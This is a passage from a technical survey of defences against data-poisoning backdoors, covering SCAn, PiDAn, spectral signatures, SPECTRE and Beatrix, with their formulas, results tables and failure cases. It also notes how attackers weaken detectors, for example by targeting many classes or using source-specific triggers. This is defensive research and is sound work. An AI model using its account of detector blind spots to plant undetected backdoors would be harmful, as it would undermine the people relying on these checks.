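This may help explain why activation clustering failed in the label-smoothing tests, where the poison made up only about 3% of its class, although that attack was also designed to reduce the separation. It also fits the all-or-nothing results on traffic signs when only the random seed changed. If two ways of dividing a class reduce the error by similar amounts, small differences in training would determine which one clustering produces.

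### SCAn: learning what normal variation looks like

K-means weights distance equally in every direction. In the calculation above, it fails to separate the poisoned examples because the class varies a great deal in a direction unrelated to the trigger. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with the Statistical Contamination Analyzer (SCAn), which first measures how much classes normally vary in each direction.

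SCAn treats a sample's representation r as the sum of two parts,

r = μₜ + ε,

where μₜ is the identity shared by everything in class t and ε is the variation of the individual sample. In face recognition, the identity is what makes a person recognisable, and the variation comes from pose, expression and lighting. The method assumes that ε has the same distribution in every class, since people smile and turn their heads in much the same ways whoever they are. This allows SCAn to learn the normal variation from many classes together, which an attacker who poisons one class can hardly influence.

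The method then proceeds as follows.

1. Using a clean reference set, estimate S, the covariance matrix of the variation. It records how strongly representations vary in each direction and which directions vary together.
2. For each class in the training data, fit a model with a single centre μₜ.
3. Fit a second model with two centres, μ₁ and μ₂, and the same variation S around both. SCAn starts from a random division, estimates the centres, reassigns each sample along the direction S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), and repeats until the groups settle.
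4. Compute how much better the second model fits.

The comparison in the last step is a likelihood-ratio test. Its statistic is

Jₜ = Σ [(r − μₜ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μₜ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μⱼ)],

where the sum covers all samples in the class and μⱼ is the centre of the group to which a sample belongs. Each term is a squared distance measured against normal variation. A gap between two groups therefore counts for little in a direction where every class spreads widely, and for a lot where classes hardly vary.

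A second centre also improves the fit of clean classes. SCAn therefore compares each class's statistic with the median over all classes and flags the class if the difference is more than about 7.4 times the typical deviation.

SCAn is mainly meant to catch source-specific attacks. When a sticker works only on stop signs, the network has to combine the sticker with the features of a stop sign, so the trigger no longer dominates the representation. In Tang and colleagues' plots of the two directions of greatest variance, the poisoned samples from such an attack overlap with the clean ones. SCAn needs only two groups whose centres differ by more than normal variation can explain, so it can work without a dominant trigger.

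Tang and colleagues tested this on 1,376 backdoored traffic-sign models and 320 backdoored CIFAR-10 models for each kind of trigger. The table gives the share of clean classes that each method wrongly flagged when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the poisoned classes.

| | Traffic signs, ordinary trigger | Traffic signs, source-specific | CIFAR-10, ordinary trigger | CIFAR-10, source-specific |
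|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for activation clustering are hard to reconcile with the results of Wang and colleagues, who also used traffic signs and ordinary triggers. In their tests, a silhouette threshold of 0.10 flagged every poisoned class but also almost 60% of the clean ones. The triggers, amounts of poisoned data and target classes differed, and the accuracy of activation clustering evidently depends on such details.

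SCAn needs a small amount of clean data. It used 1,000 clean images in the comparison above, and in another test a reference set amounting to 0.3% of the training data was enough. It still worked when up to 17% of the reference images in each class were poisoned, whereas the frequency detector failed after a single poisoned image entered its reference set. SCAn is probably more tolerant because it uses the reference set only to estimate the general spread of the data, which a minority of odd samples changes only moderately.

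Because SCAn flags classes that stand out from the others, an attacker can weaken it by targeting many classes at once. With a reference set of 1% of the training data, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes when there were eight or more triggers, each with its own target class. More clean data helped as long as fewer than half of the classes were targets. Beyond that point, the attack became conspicuous because it lowered the model's accuracy, which fell from 76.3% to 71.1% on ImageNet. The attack success rate also fell, from 99.3% to 58.4%.

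The assumption of shared variation is plausible for faces and road signs, but less so for a dataset with both aeroplanes and cats, which do not vary in the same ways. SCAn still worked on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the assumption need not hold exactly. Natural subgroups can also raise SCAn's score. In a large set of faces, classes that mixed pictures of babies and adults scored higher than other clean classes, though well below the poisoned ones.

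SCAn can also check inputs while a model is in use by adding each new input to its predicted class and repeating the test. The false positive rate was below 0.5% at a detection rate of 95%. However, Tang and colleagues estimate that the method needs about 50 triggered inputs before it detects further ones reliably, so an attacker who needs only one success would probably evade detection.

### PiDAn: removing the main directions first

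Finding the poisoned class is easier than picking out the poisoned samples in it. When Wang and colleagues tested SCAn, it found between 83% and 100% of the poisoned classes. Within those classes, it flagged about 65% of the poisoned samples and a third of the clean ones on ImageNet. On traffic signs, it flagged about 34% of the poisoned samples and 52% of the clean ones, which is worse than choosing at random. Wang and colleagues were presenting a rival method, so SCAn might do better if its inventors ran the tests.

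The rival method, PiDAn, avoids clustering the representations themselves. It first finds the main directions of variation in a class, enough of them to account for 95% of the variance, and places them in a matrix P. It then finds a list of weights a, one per sample and with a total squared length of 1, that maximises

aᵀXᵀ(I − PPᵀ)Xa,

where the columns of X are the samples' representations and the factor (I − PPᵀ) removes everything that lies along the main directions. Clean samples are usually more numerous and more varied, so they largely determine those directions and have little left after the removal. Poisoned samples have more left, and get larger weights. PiDAn flags a class if two bell curves fit its weights much better than one, and then uses k-means on the weights to separate the samples. In terms of the calculation above, it takes away the wide direction before k-means has a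 chance to cut along it.

In its inventors' tests, PiDAn identified 95% to 99% of the poisoned samples. It wrongly flagged 3% to 4% of the clean samples on ImageNet and 12% to 13% on traffic signs. Activation clustering, when applied to the class known to be poisoned, identified 71% to 83% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 7% to 17% of the clean ones. It did about as well against source-specific triggers as against ordinary ones, so at this level of poisoning its main difficulty was recognising which class to split.

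The ImageNet tests used a large amount of poison, adding 400 poisoned images to 800 clean ones. When there were only 5% as many poisoned samples as clean ones, PiDAn's score for the poisoned class fell to about 2, below the threshold of 3. Like SCAn, PiDAn needs some clean data, which it uses to centre the representations.

### Clustering what each input feature contributes

A more recent method replaces both the representation and the clustering algorithm. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) worked on a network that classifies records of computer traffic, each with 121 features, as harmless or malicious. In this type of network, the output before the final step is a linear function of any single input, so they could compute exactly how much each feature contributed to each prediction. They clustered these contributions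 with HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions, leaves stray points unassigned and does not require the number of clusters in advance.

The attacker's trigger was an unusual value in one feature, planted in 1% of the data. Among the records that the model classified as harmless, HDBSCAN placed 3,233 of the 3,236 with the trigger in a cluster of their own. When the trigger used two features, it did so for 3,143 of 3,573 (88%). Comparing the clusters' average contributions then identified the features responsible. The team used this to delete the connections that carried the backdoor, without retraining. With the single-feature trigger, accuracy on triggered malicious traffic rose from 5% to 91%, the same as on malicious traffic without the trigger.

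A defender might have found this trigger more simply by counting the values in its column, because the trigger's value lay outside the range of the clean data. Høyheim and colleagues did not compare their method with other detectors. They note that it cannot distinguish a backdoor from a strong natural correlation, so an expert has to decide whether a suspicious feature has an innocent explanation.

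### Combining clustering with spectral scores

Clustering assigns each sample to a group, whereas the spectral signatures method scores each sample by its squared distance from the class average along the direction of greatest variation. Tamang (2026) combined the two methods in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* and tested the combination on medical images.

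The clustering part reduces each class to ten dimensions with PCA, runs k-means with two centres and flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of the class. This limit is meant to stop the method from flagging half of every clean class. The spectral part ranks the samples within their class from 0 to 1. The combined score is the average of that rank and the clustering flag, which is 1 for flagged samples and 0 for the rest.

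Tamang used CIFAR-10 and a set of 4,708 small chest X-rays labelled as normal or pneumonia. The trigger was a white square of three by three pixels. Each dataset was tested at four poison rates (0%, 1%, 5% and 10% of the whole training set) with five random seeds per rate, for a total of 40 runs. The table shows the averages for the poisoned runs. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random poisoned sample above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

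| Data | Poison rate, whole set | Poisoned share of target class | Clustering, detection rate | Spectral score, AUROC | Combined score, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 4% | 99.6% | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.8% | 0.940 | 0.999 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 99.5% | 0.894 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.963 |
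| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.545 | 0.545 |

Clustering caught almost all the poisoned X-rays even when they made up only 4% of their class. By the simplified calculation, they must have been more than four standard deviations from the clean ones. Clustering is therefore harder when the share of poisoned samples is low, but it can still work.

On CIFAR-10 at the highest poison rate, both detectors failed although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered images. That rate, 10% of the whole set, added 5,000 poisoned images to the 5,000 already in the target class, so half of the class was poison. Clustering flagged nothing in any class or run, presumably because the smaller cluster exceeded the 35% limit. Poison would reach 35% of the target class at a rate of about 5.4%, slightly above the middle rate tested. Beyond that, the limit would prevent flagging even if clustering separated poisoned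 from clean images perfectly.

Tamang does not explain why the spectral score fails, but simple geometry seems to account for it. If a class consists of two equally large groups, its average lies halfway between them, so a score based on distance from the average cannot tell them apart. If only a tenth of the class is poison, the average lies close to the clean samples, and the poison is about nine times as far from it as they are. This would also explain why the spectral AUROC in the table falls as the poisoned share of the class grows.

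An attack this large is easy to notice by counting the labels, at least in a balanced dataset. The target class had 10,000 images, more than twice as many as the other classes.

The guard also let through some false alarms. On clean CIFAR-10 data, three of the five runs flagged nothing, while the other two flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images. Tamang gives no explanation for the difference. The counts would fit a single class of 5,000 images splitting about 65/35 in one run and 70/30 in the other, just within the limit. Chen and colleagues' clean 4s, which also split 70/30, would have caused the same error. A lower limit would prevent some of these errors but miss poison that makes up a larger share of its class.

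The rule for combining detectors also matters. Tamang also tried flagging only the samples that both methods flagged. In the one X-ray run he details, clustering alone caught all the poison with no false positives, and requiring agreement lowered the detection rate to 61.7%. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for models that many participants train together without pooling their data, instead treats a sample as suspicious if either method flags it. It has no guard, so it always treats the smaller cluster of a class as suspicious. This misses less poison, but it adds a group of clean samples from every clean class to the suspicious set.

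## Scoring samples along the direction that gives them away: spectral signatures and SPECTRE

The spectral signatures method of Tran and colleagues ranks samples by their distance from the class average along the direction of greatest variation, whereas clustering assigns each sample to a group. The ranking is useful if the poison causes most of that variation. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to cases where ordinary variation exceeds the variation caused by the poison.

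### Computing the score

The method takes each class in turn. If the representations of its n samples are r₁ to rₙ, the steps are as follows.

1. Compute the class average r̄ and subtract it from every representation.
2. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector v. This is the direction of length 1 along which the samples vary most, also known as the first principal component.
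3. Give each sample the score τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)².
4. Remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned samples, and retrain from scratch.

The square matters because v and −v describe the same line, so the poisoned samples can fall at either end of it. The formula in *SCRUB-FL* omits the square, so a defender who uses that formula should rank samples by absolute value.

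The extra half in the last step is a safety margin, but it means discarding more clean data. The algorithm is not given the target class, so it removes the same number of images from every class. With an allowance of 250 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, it discards 375 images from each of the ten classes, and at least 3,500 of those 3,750 are clean. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, this hardly reduced accuracy, and the retrained models classified 92% to 93% of clean test images correctly.

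Poison can take over the top direction because it adds variance along one line. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class and Δ the difference between the clean and poisoned averages. The covariance matrix of the whole class is then

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The first two terms come from the spread within each group. The last term adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the line joining the two averages, and none perpendicular to it.

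This effect appears in real representations. For clean bird images, the three largest singular values were 1,194, 1,116 and 968. After Tran and colleagues added images of planes with a trigger, labelled as birds, the top three were 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130. The new second and third values are close to the original first and second, so the poison evidently added one direction with a larger singular value than the existing ones.

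### The separation lemma

Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which the score works. Suppose that neither the clean nor the poisoned samples have a variance above σ² in any direction, and that ε is below 1/2. If

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some threshold along v separates the two groups, in the sense that less than a share ε of the clean samples lies beyond it and less than a share ε of the poisoned samples falls short of it.

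The proof first shows that v points largely along the gap. Since v is the direction of greatest variance, the variance along it is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², the amount the gap creates along its own line. Ordinary spread can supply at most σ² of this, which is too little to account for most of it when the condition holds, so most of it must come from the gap. The proof then uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most 1/k² of any distribution lies more than k standard deviations from its average. Setting k = 1/√ε limits the share of stray samples in each group to ε.

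The required distance grows quickly as the poison becomes rarer. For comparison, the last column of the table gives a rougher figure, σ/√(ε(1 − ε)). This is the distance at which the line to the poison becomes the top direction in the hardest case, where the class hardly varies along that line.

| Poisoned share of the class | Distance the lemma requires | Distance at which the top direction changes, hardest case |
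|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7σ | 3.3σ |
| 5% | 11σ | 4.6σ |
| 1% | 24.5σ | 10.1σ |

The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. It relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for distributions of every shape, including ones with many extreme values. At a poison share of 5%, the inequality allows one clean sample in twenty to lie more than 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, whereas fewer than one in 100,000 would in a normal distribution.

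The method seems to work for the bird class without the lemma's condition holding. Adding the planes moved the class average by 6.2. If there were 500 planes among 5,500 images, the two groups were about 68 apart. The clean birds had a standard deviation (σ) of about 17 in their widest direction, so the distance was about 4σ. That is half of what the lemma requires at that share of planes, but just above the 3.5σ at which the top direction should change.

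With 5% poison, the guarantee still permits almost as many clean samples as poisoned ones beyond the threshold. A version for finite samples, rather than idealised distributions, requires a squared distance of 10σ²/ε and a number of samples that grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. The lemma explains why the score can work, but a defender cannot use it to certify a dataset, because checking its condition would require knowing which samples are poisoned.

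### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one 5,000-image class. Each trigger was a single pixel or a small X or L shape. The table shows three of the triggers. Its last column gives the share of triggered images that a network trained only on clean data misclassifies as the target class.

| Target class | Poisoned images | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after | Clean network |
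|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Horse | 500 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% | 0.8% |

In the worst of the 36 runs, the method removed 375 images from the bird class, 193 poisoned and 182 clean, and left 57 poisoned images behind. Those 57 made up 1.2% of the class, too little to plant the backdoor again. A poorly learned trigger makes poisoned images harder to find, but it also means that more of them must survive removal for the attack to work.

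Over the 18 runs with 500 poisoned images each, the method missed only 19 of the 9,000, and at most seven in any run. With 250 per run, it missed 116 of 4,500, half of them in one case. After retraining, the attack success rate was more than one percentage point above the clean network's in only one run (2.6% compared with 1.1%). But all the attacks used small fixed triggers and false labels, and the method was given the number of poisoned images. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) examines how to tune the score for models of program code.

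A defender who scores several classes also has to decide how to compare scores across them. Tamang ranks samples within each class, so the top 5% of a clean class looks as suspicious as the top 5% of a poisoned one. In one chest X-ray run with 235 poisoned images, the 235 highest-ranked images included only 31.1% of the poisoned ones, even though every image in the top 10% of the target class was poisoned.

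This way of ranking also limits the AUROC. Even if every poisoned image ranked above every clean image in its class, the AUROC over both classes would be about 0.94 in that run, and Tamang measured 0.941. The ranking therefore explains most of the decline in the X-ray results as the poison rate rises. It does not explain the failure on CIFAR-10 at the highest rate, where perfect ranking within the target class would still give about 0.78. The lemma does not cover that case, because half of the class is poisoned.

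### An example where the plain score fails

Suppose representations have two coordinates, x and y. The clean samples are centred on (0, 0), with a variance of 25 along x and 1 along y. The poisoned samples make up 5% of the class and have the same spread, but are centred on (0, 6).

In a plot, the two groups would be easy to tell apart, because the poison lies six standard deviations from the clean samples along y. But the total variance along y is only

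1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 6² = 2.71,

compared with 25 along x. The top direction is therefore x, where clean and poisoned samples have the same distribution. Removing the 7.5% of samples with the highest scores would remove about 7.5% of the poison, no better than choosing at random. The poison would have to be more than 22 away, instead of 6, before y became the top direction.

Hayase and colleagues found the same pattern in CIFAR-10 representations. With 250 poisoned images from one of their attacks, the clean and poisoned samples overlapped completely in the two directions of greatest variance but separated clearly in two other directions, where the class varied much less.

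### How SPECTRE works

SPECTRE first whitens the data, which means rescaling it so that ordinary variation is equal in every direction. Any unusual variance that remains should then come from the poison. SCAn, described above, also measures distance relative to normal variation, but it estimates that variation from a clean reference set, while SPECTRE estimates it from the poisoned class itself.

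1. Project the centred representations onto the k directions of greatest variance.
2. Estimate the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the clean samples with a method that tolerates a minority of bad ones.
3. Whiten every sample h by computing h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂).
4. Compute a quantum entropy score for each sample, and remove 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned samples, highest scores first.

The projection is necessary because the number of samples needed for robust estimation grows with the square of the number of dimensions. The CIFAR-10 representations had 4,096 dimensions, but each class had only about 5,000 images.

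The robust estimate comes from an earlier algorithm for data that follow a bell curve except for a corrupted minority. The algorithm computes the covariance of all the samples and looks for a quadratic function of the data that varies more than it would if the data followed a bell curve with that covariance. If it finds one, it discards the samples where the function's values are most extreme and starts again, stopping when it finds no such function. A similar procedure then estimates the mean.

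After whitening, the defender could score each sample by its squared length, which counts every direction equally, or by its squared projection on the top direction, which ignores all the others. In *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) showed that squared length can miss a group of outliers that all lean the same way without being unusually long, while the top direction can miss outliers that lie in several different directions. Their score gives every direction some weight, and more weight to directions with more variance. It is named after a measure from quantum mechanics of how evenly the weights are spread, but the calculation runs on an ordinary computer.

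SPECTRE uses the variant

τᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀ Q h̃ᵢ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1)).

Here Σ̃ is the average of h̃ᵢh̃ᵢᵀ over all samples in the class, ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest eigenvalue, I is the identity matrix and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. The matrix exponential turns the variance in each principal direction into a weight. A direction with the normal variance of 1 gets a weight of 1, and the direction with the most variance gets e^α. With α = 4, which Hayase and colleagues use throughout, the top direction gets a weight of about 55, and a direction with half as much excess variance gets about 7.4. When α is 0, the score is the squared length divided by k. As α grows without limit, the score approaches the squared projection on the top direction.

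### The example again

With a perfect estimate of the clean covariance, whitening divides x by 5 and leaves y unchanged, so clean samples have a variance of 1 in both directions. The poison is still 6 away along y, which raises the average squared value there to 1 + 0.05 × 6² = 2.8 and makes y the top direction.

The weights are 1 for x and 54.6 for y, which add up to 55.6. A poisoned sample at (0, 6) scores

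36 × 54.6 / 55.6 ≈ 35.

A clean sample at (15, 0), three standard deviations out along x, has a whitened position of (3, 0) and scores 9/55.6 ≈ 0.16. The plain method would rank it far above the poisoned sample. Removing the top 7.5% of samples by the new score removes nearly all the poisoned ones, along with the clean samples furthest out along y, about 2.6% of all clean samples.

Ordinary whitening, which uses the covariance of the whole class, would undo this advantage. It divides y by the square root of 2.71, a variance inflated by the poison itself, so every direction ends up with a variance of exactly 1 and gets equal weight in the score. The poisoned sample then scores about 6.0 and the clean one about 4.5. Some difference remains because the poison is still far from the average, but the variances no longer show which direction separates it from the clean samples. The covariance estimate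 therefore has to describe the clean samples alone.

The choice of α matters more in high dimensions than in this two-dimensional example, where squared length would also rank the poisoned sample above the clean one. With 100 whitened dimensions, a clean sample's squared length averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14 if the data follow a bell curve. A shift of 6 in one direction adds only 36, or about 2.5 standard deviations. With α = 4 and poison in only one direction, the same shift raises the score from an average of 1 to about 13, while clean scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5.

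### Evidence for SPECTRE

Hayase and colleagues tested a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 trucks labelled as deer. The plain score worked with 500 poisoned images but failed with about 64 to 256, even though the backdoor was often still effective at those numbers.

| Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | Removed by plain score | Attack success after | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after |
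|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| 62 | 33.1% | 0 | 51.9% | 59 | 0.0% |
| 31 | 7.5% | 0 | 2.3% | 30 | 0.0% |

The plain score does much worse here than it did for Tran and colleagues, who introduced it. It left 147 of 250 poisoned images, whereas they never had more than 57 left. Hayase and colleagues copied the earlier set-up closely, but they were presenting a rival method, and this table covers only one trigger and one pair of classes. Performance near the lower limit probably depends a lot on details that neither team studied.

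Attack success rose after the plain defence in two rows. Hayase and colleagues attribute the increases to the removal of clean images, but chance could also explain them, because they retrained only once per defence. In another test with 125 poisoned images, filtering by the plain score again removed none of them, yet attack success fell from 61.6% to 34.8%.

SPECTRE also outperformed the plain score on triggers other than pixels. When the trigger was a wave pattern spread over the whole image, SPECTRE removed 493 of 500 poisoned images, while the plain score removed 19. SPECTRE also caught every poisoned image in twelve clean-label runs, some of which had as few as 62 poisoned images.

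Hayase and colleagues left out some of the steps to see which ones matter. The table gives the number of poisoned images each version removed.

| Attack | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| Wave pattern | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Two wave patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Clean-label | 125 | 79 | 124 | 125 |

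Ordinary whitening helped in most cases, and it did almost as well as robust whitening against the clean-label attack. This agrees with the example, where a difference in distance remained after ordinary whitening. The robust estimate made the most difference when the attack used two triggers and few poisoned samples.

They also varied α in three attacks, which used one, two or three trigger pixels. The numbers below show how many poisoned images were left after removal, so lower is better.

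| Attack | Poisoned images | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | Top direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| Two pixels | 250 | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| Three pixels | 62 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Neither squared length nor the top direction alone worked every time. With 500 poisoned images, the poison varied strongly in many directions after whitening, and the top direction pointed about 36 degrees away from the line between the two groups. With only 62, the poison stood out in a single direction, and squared length weakened that signal by including all the other directions. An α of 4 was best or tied for best in all three attacks, but three attacks are not much evidence that it would suit others.

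### Choosing the number of dimensions

SPECTRE is much more sensitive to k, the number of dimensions it keeps. If k is too small, the projection can discard the direction that separates the poisoned data from the clean data. If k is too large, the projection includes directions where the clean data have too many extreme values for the robust estimate to work. The value of k had to be 55 or less against a clean-label attack with 500 poisoned images but at least 85 against a two-pixel attack with 31, so no fixed value could work for both.

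The defender cannot choose k by counting the poisoned samples removed, so Hayase and colleagues run SPECTRE for each candidate k, estimate the clean covariance from the samples that remain, and whiten the whole class with that estimate. They then choose the k that gives the highest average score. The score is higher when SPECTRE has removed the poison, because any poison left behind inflates the covariance estimate and makes the poisoned samples stand out less after whitening.

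| Choice of k | Poison removed, average over attacks | Poison removed, worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 76.5% | 0% |
| Always 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Chosen by the test | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best possible for each attack | 98.6% | 90.3% |

The same test can find the target class. SPECTRE tries every class and every k, then selects the class with the highest average score. It identified the right class for every attack with a success rate above 33%. SPECTRE then removes samples from that class only, which preserves clean data in the others. But it always selects exactly one class, so it removes samples even when the data contain no poison, and it could miss poison in some classes when an attack has several targets.

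In nine other pairs of classes, SPECTRE removed at least 94% of the poison whenever the trigger was a single pixel, but it did less well on some of these pairs when the trigger was three pixels. In the three-pixel tests with 125 poisoned images, it removed none of the deer labelled as cars and only one of the dogs labelled as cats. In the test with 500 planes labelled as trucks, it removed 374, and the attack still worked on 57.6% of triggered images. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges clean and poisoned samples at an earlier layer than the one they used. If so, a better score would not help, and the defender would need a different layer. The attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to reduce the separation probably pose a similar problem.

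### A theoretical justification

SPECTRE began as an empirical method. The first proof that robust whitening can remove poison came from work on federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. In *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) assume that clean and poisoned representations each follow a bell curve, and that the poison varies less than the clean data in every direction. They measure the distance ρ between the clean and poisoned averages in units of the clean standard deviation along the line between them. In the example above, ρ is 6.

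Their theorem states that, for any chosen power m, filtering reduces the poisoned share from ε to at most a constant times ε^m, with a probability of at least 9/10, if there are enough samples and

ρ ≥ c √(log(1/ε) + ξ).

Here ξ is the largest ratio of the poison's variance to the clean variance in any direction, and c is a constant that depends on m. The proof also applies to ordinary training on a single dataset.

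When poison is rare, this condition is much easier to meet than the one in the earlier lemma. If the poisoned share falls from 10% to 1%, the distance the lemma requires more than triples, while the distance required here grows by at most about 40%. Variation in other directions no longer matters, because ρ depends only on the spread along the line between the groups. Part of the improvement comes from the stronger assumption that the data follow a bell curve, which has few extreme values.

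Wang and colleagues also show that the result requires the robust estimate. They construct data like those in the example, where clean samples vary little in the direction of the poison and a lot elsewhere. On these data, filtering by the plain score removes only clean samples, which raises the poisoned share. After ordinary whitening, the top direction is essentially random.

But the theorem does not cover the experiments. The number of samples it requires grows with d²/ε³, where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the fraction of samples that are poisoned. With 32 dimensions and 5% poison, this expression is about 8 million, ignoring constants, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images. In the single-pixel attack with 500 poisoned images, the poison also varied strongly in many directions, which violates the theorem's assumption, but SPECTRE still caught it. The proof also applies only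 to the version that uses just the top direction, so it does not justify preferring α = 4.

The same work shows that a good filter may achieve little when training never stops. In a test on handwritten characters with 3% malicious participants, SPECTRE slowed the backdoor more than the other defences did. But a few poisoned contributions got through in each round, and after 12,000 rounds the attack succeeded almost every time. Wang and colleagues reduced the success rate to 0.13% by adding a second model trained only on filtered contributions. They stopped training it early, before it could learn the backdoor from the remaining poison.

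## Other signals in the representations: feature correlations, neighbours and influence

Most of the detectors described so far need the average poisoned representation to differ from the average clean one, but that difference can be small. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), plots of CIFAR-10 models trained with 1% poisoned data suggest that training pulls the representations of all images with a given label towards the same average, until those of poisoned and clean images are nearly identical. Sample-specific triggers reduce the difference further. In these cases, a defender can instead look at which features occur together, which samples lie near each other, or how each sample would change the model.

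### Beatrix: which features occur together

Many convolutional networks average the grid of values from each filter, or channel, to a single number before the final step, which discards where in the image the channel was active. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, use the whole grids. They write each channel's grid as a row of numbers, stack the rows into a matrix v, and compute the Gram matrix

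G = vvᵀ.

The entry Gᵢⱼ is the product of channels i and j at each position, summed over all positions. It is large when both channels are active in the same places.

Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions. In a clean image, both channels have the values (2, 0). In a triggered image, one channel has (2, 0) and the other (0, 2). Each channel averages 1 in both images, but the entry that links the two channels is 2×2 + 0×0 = 4 for the clean image and 2×0 + 0×2 = 0 for the triggered one.

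Beatrix also uses higher-order Gram matrices,

Gᵖ = (vᵖ(vᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p),

which raise every value to the power p before multiplying and take the p-th root of each entry afterwards. These respond more to strong activations. If both channels have the values (5, 0), the linking entry is 25 at the first order, and it is also 25 if both have (4, 3). At the second order, the entries are 25 and about 18.4.

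The same reasoning applies to groups of samples. If a group's representation vectors have average μ and covariance S, its average Gram matrix is μμᵀ + S. Two groups with the same μ but different S therefore have different average Gram matrices. SCAn cannot use this difference because it assumes that both groups have the same covariance.

To score an input, Beatrix compares it with clean images of the class that the model predicts.

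1. Compute the Gram matrices of the clean images, usually for orders 1 to 4.
2. For each entry, find the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance from the median. The normal range extends 10 MADs either side of the median.
3. Give each entry of the new input's matrices a score of 0 if it lies within the range. Otherwise, divide its distance beyond the nearest limit by that limit.
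4. Average the scores over all entries, and flag the input if the result exceeds a chosen percentile of the clean images' scores, such as the 95th.

To decide whether a whole class is poisoned, the method compares the flagged and unflagged samples with a statistical test that does not assume the features are normally distributed. About 60% of the features that Ma and colleagues examined failed a test for normality.

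The method used 30 clean images per class. Eight were enough to identify the target class, and the method still worked when five of the 30 were poisoned. The table shows F1 scores against sample-specific triggers. The first two datasets were tested with one attack and ImageNet with another. Half of the inputs in the second task carried triggers.

| Task | Data | Beatrix | SCAn | Activation clustering |
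|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the target class | Traffic signs | 91.1% | 36.9% | 11.1% |
| Find the target class | CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 47.1% | 42.1% |
| Find the target class | ImageNet | 91.9% | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Find triggered inputs | Traffic signs | 99.8% | 75.3% | not tested |
| Find triggered inputs | CIFAR-10 | 97.2% | 33.0% | not tested |
| Find triggered inputs | ImageNet | 98.7% | 58.0% | not tested |

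Beatrix was only slightly better than SCAn at finding the target class when the triggers were ordinary, scoring 96.8% on traffic signs compared with SCAn's 96.2%. It was weaker on data other than images. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 75.2% of triggered inputs in one attack on a text classifier and 89.8% in another.

*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2023) reports very different results for the same sample-specific attack on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network. Beatrix caught 0.4% of the poisoned training images and wrongly flagged 10.9% of the clean ones, while SCAn caught 99.2% of the poisoned images. When Ma and colleagues tested incoming images, Beatrix had caught 99.0% and SCAn 28.6%. Yuan and colleagues gave the detectors only ten clean images per class and were presenting a rival method, but neither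 fact explains why SCAn did so much better. Defenders should therefore test both detectors on the network they want to protect before relying on either.

Beatrix is fast. With four orders, it takes about 35 microseconds per image once the model has computed the representation, whereas SCAn takes 13.6 seconds because it refits its model for each new input. However, Beatrix's matrices are large, with 131,328 distinct entries per order for a layer with 512 channels.

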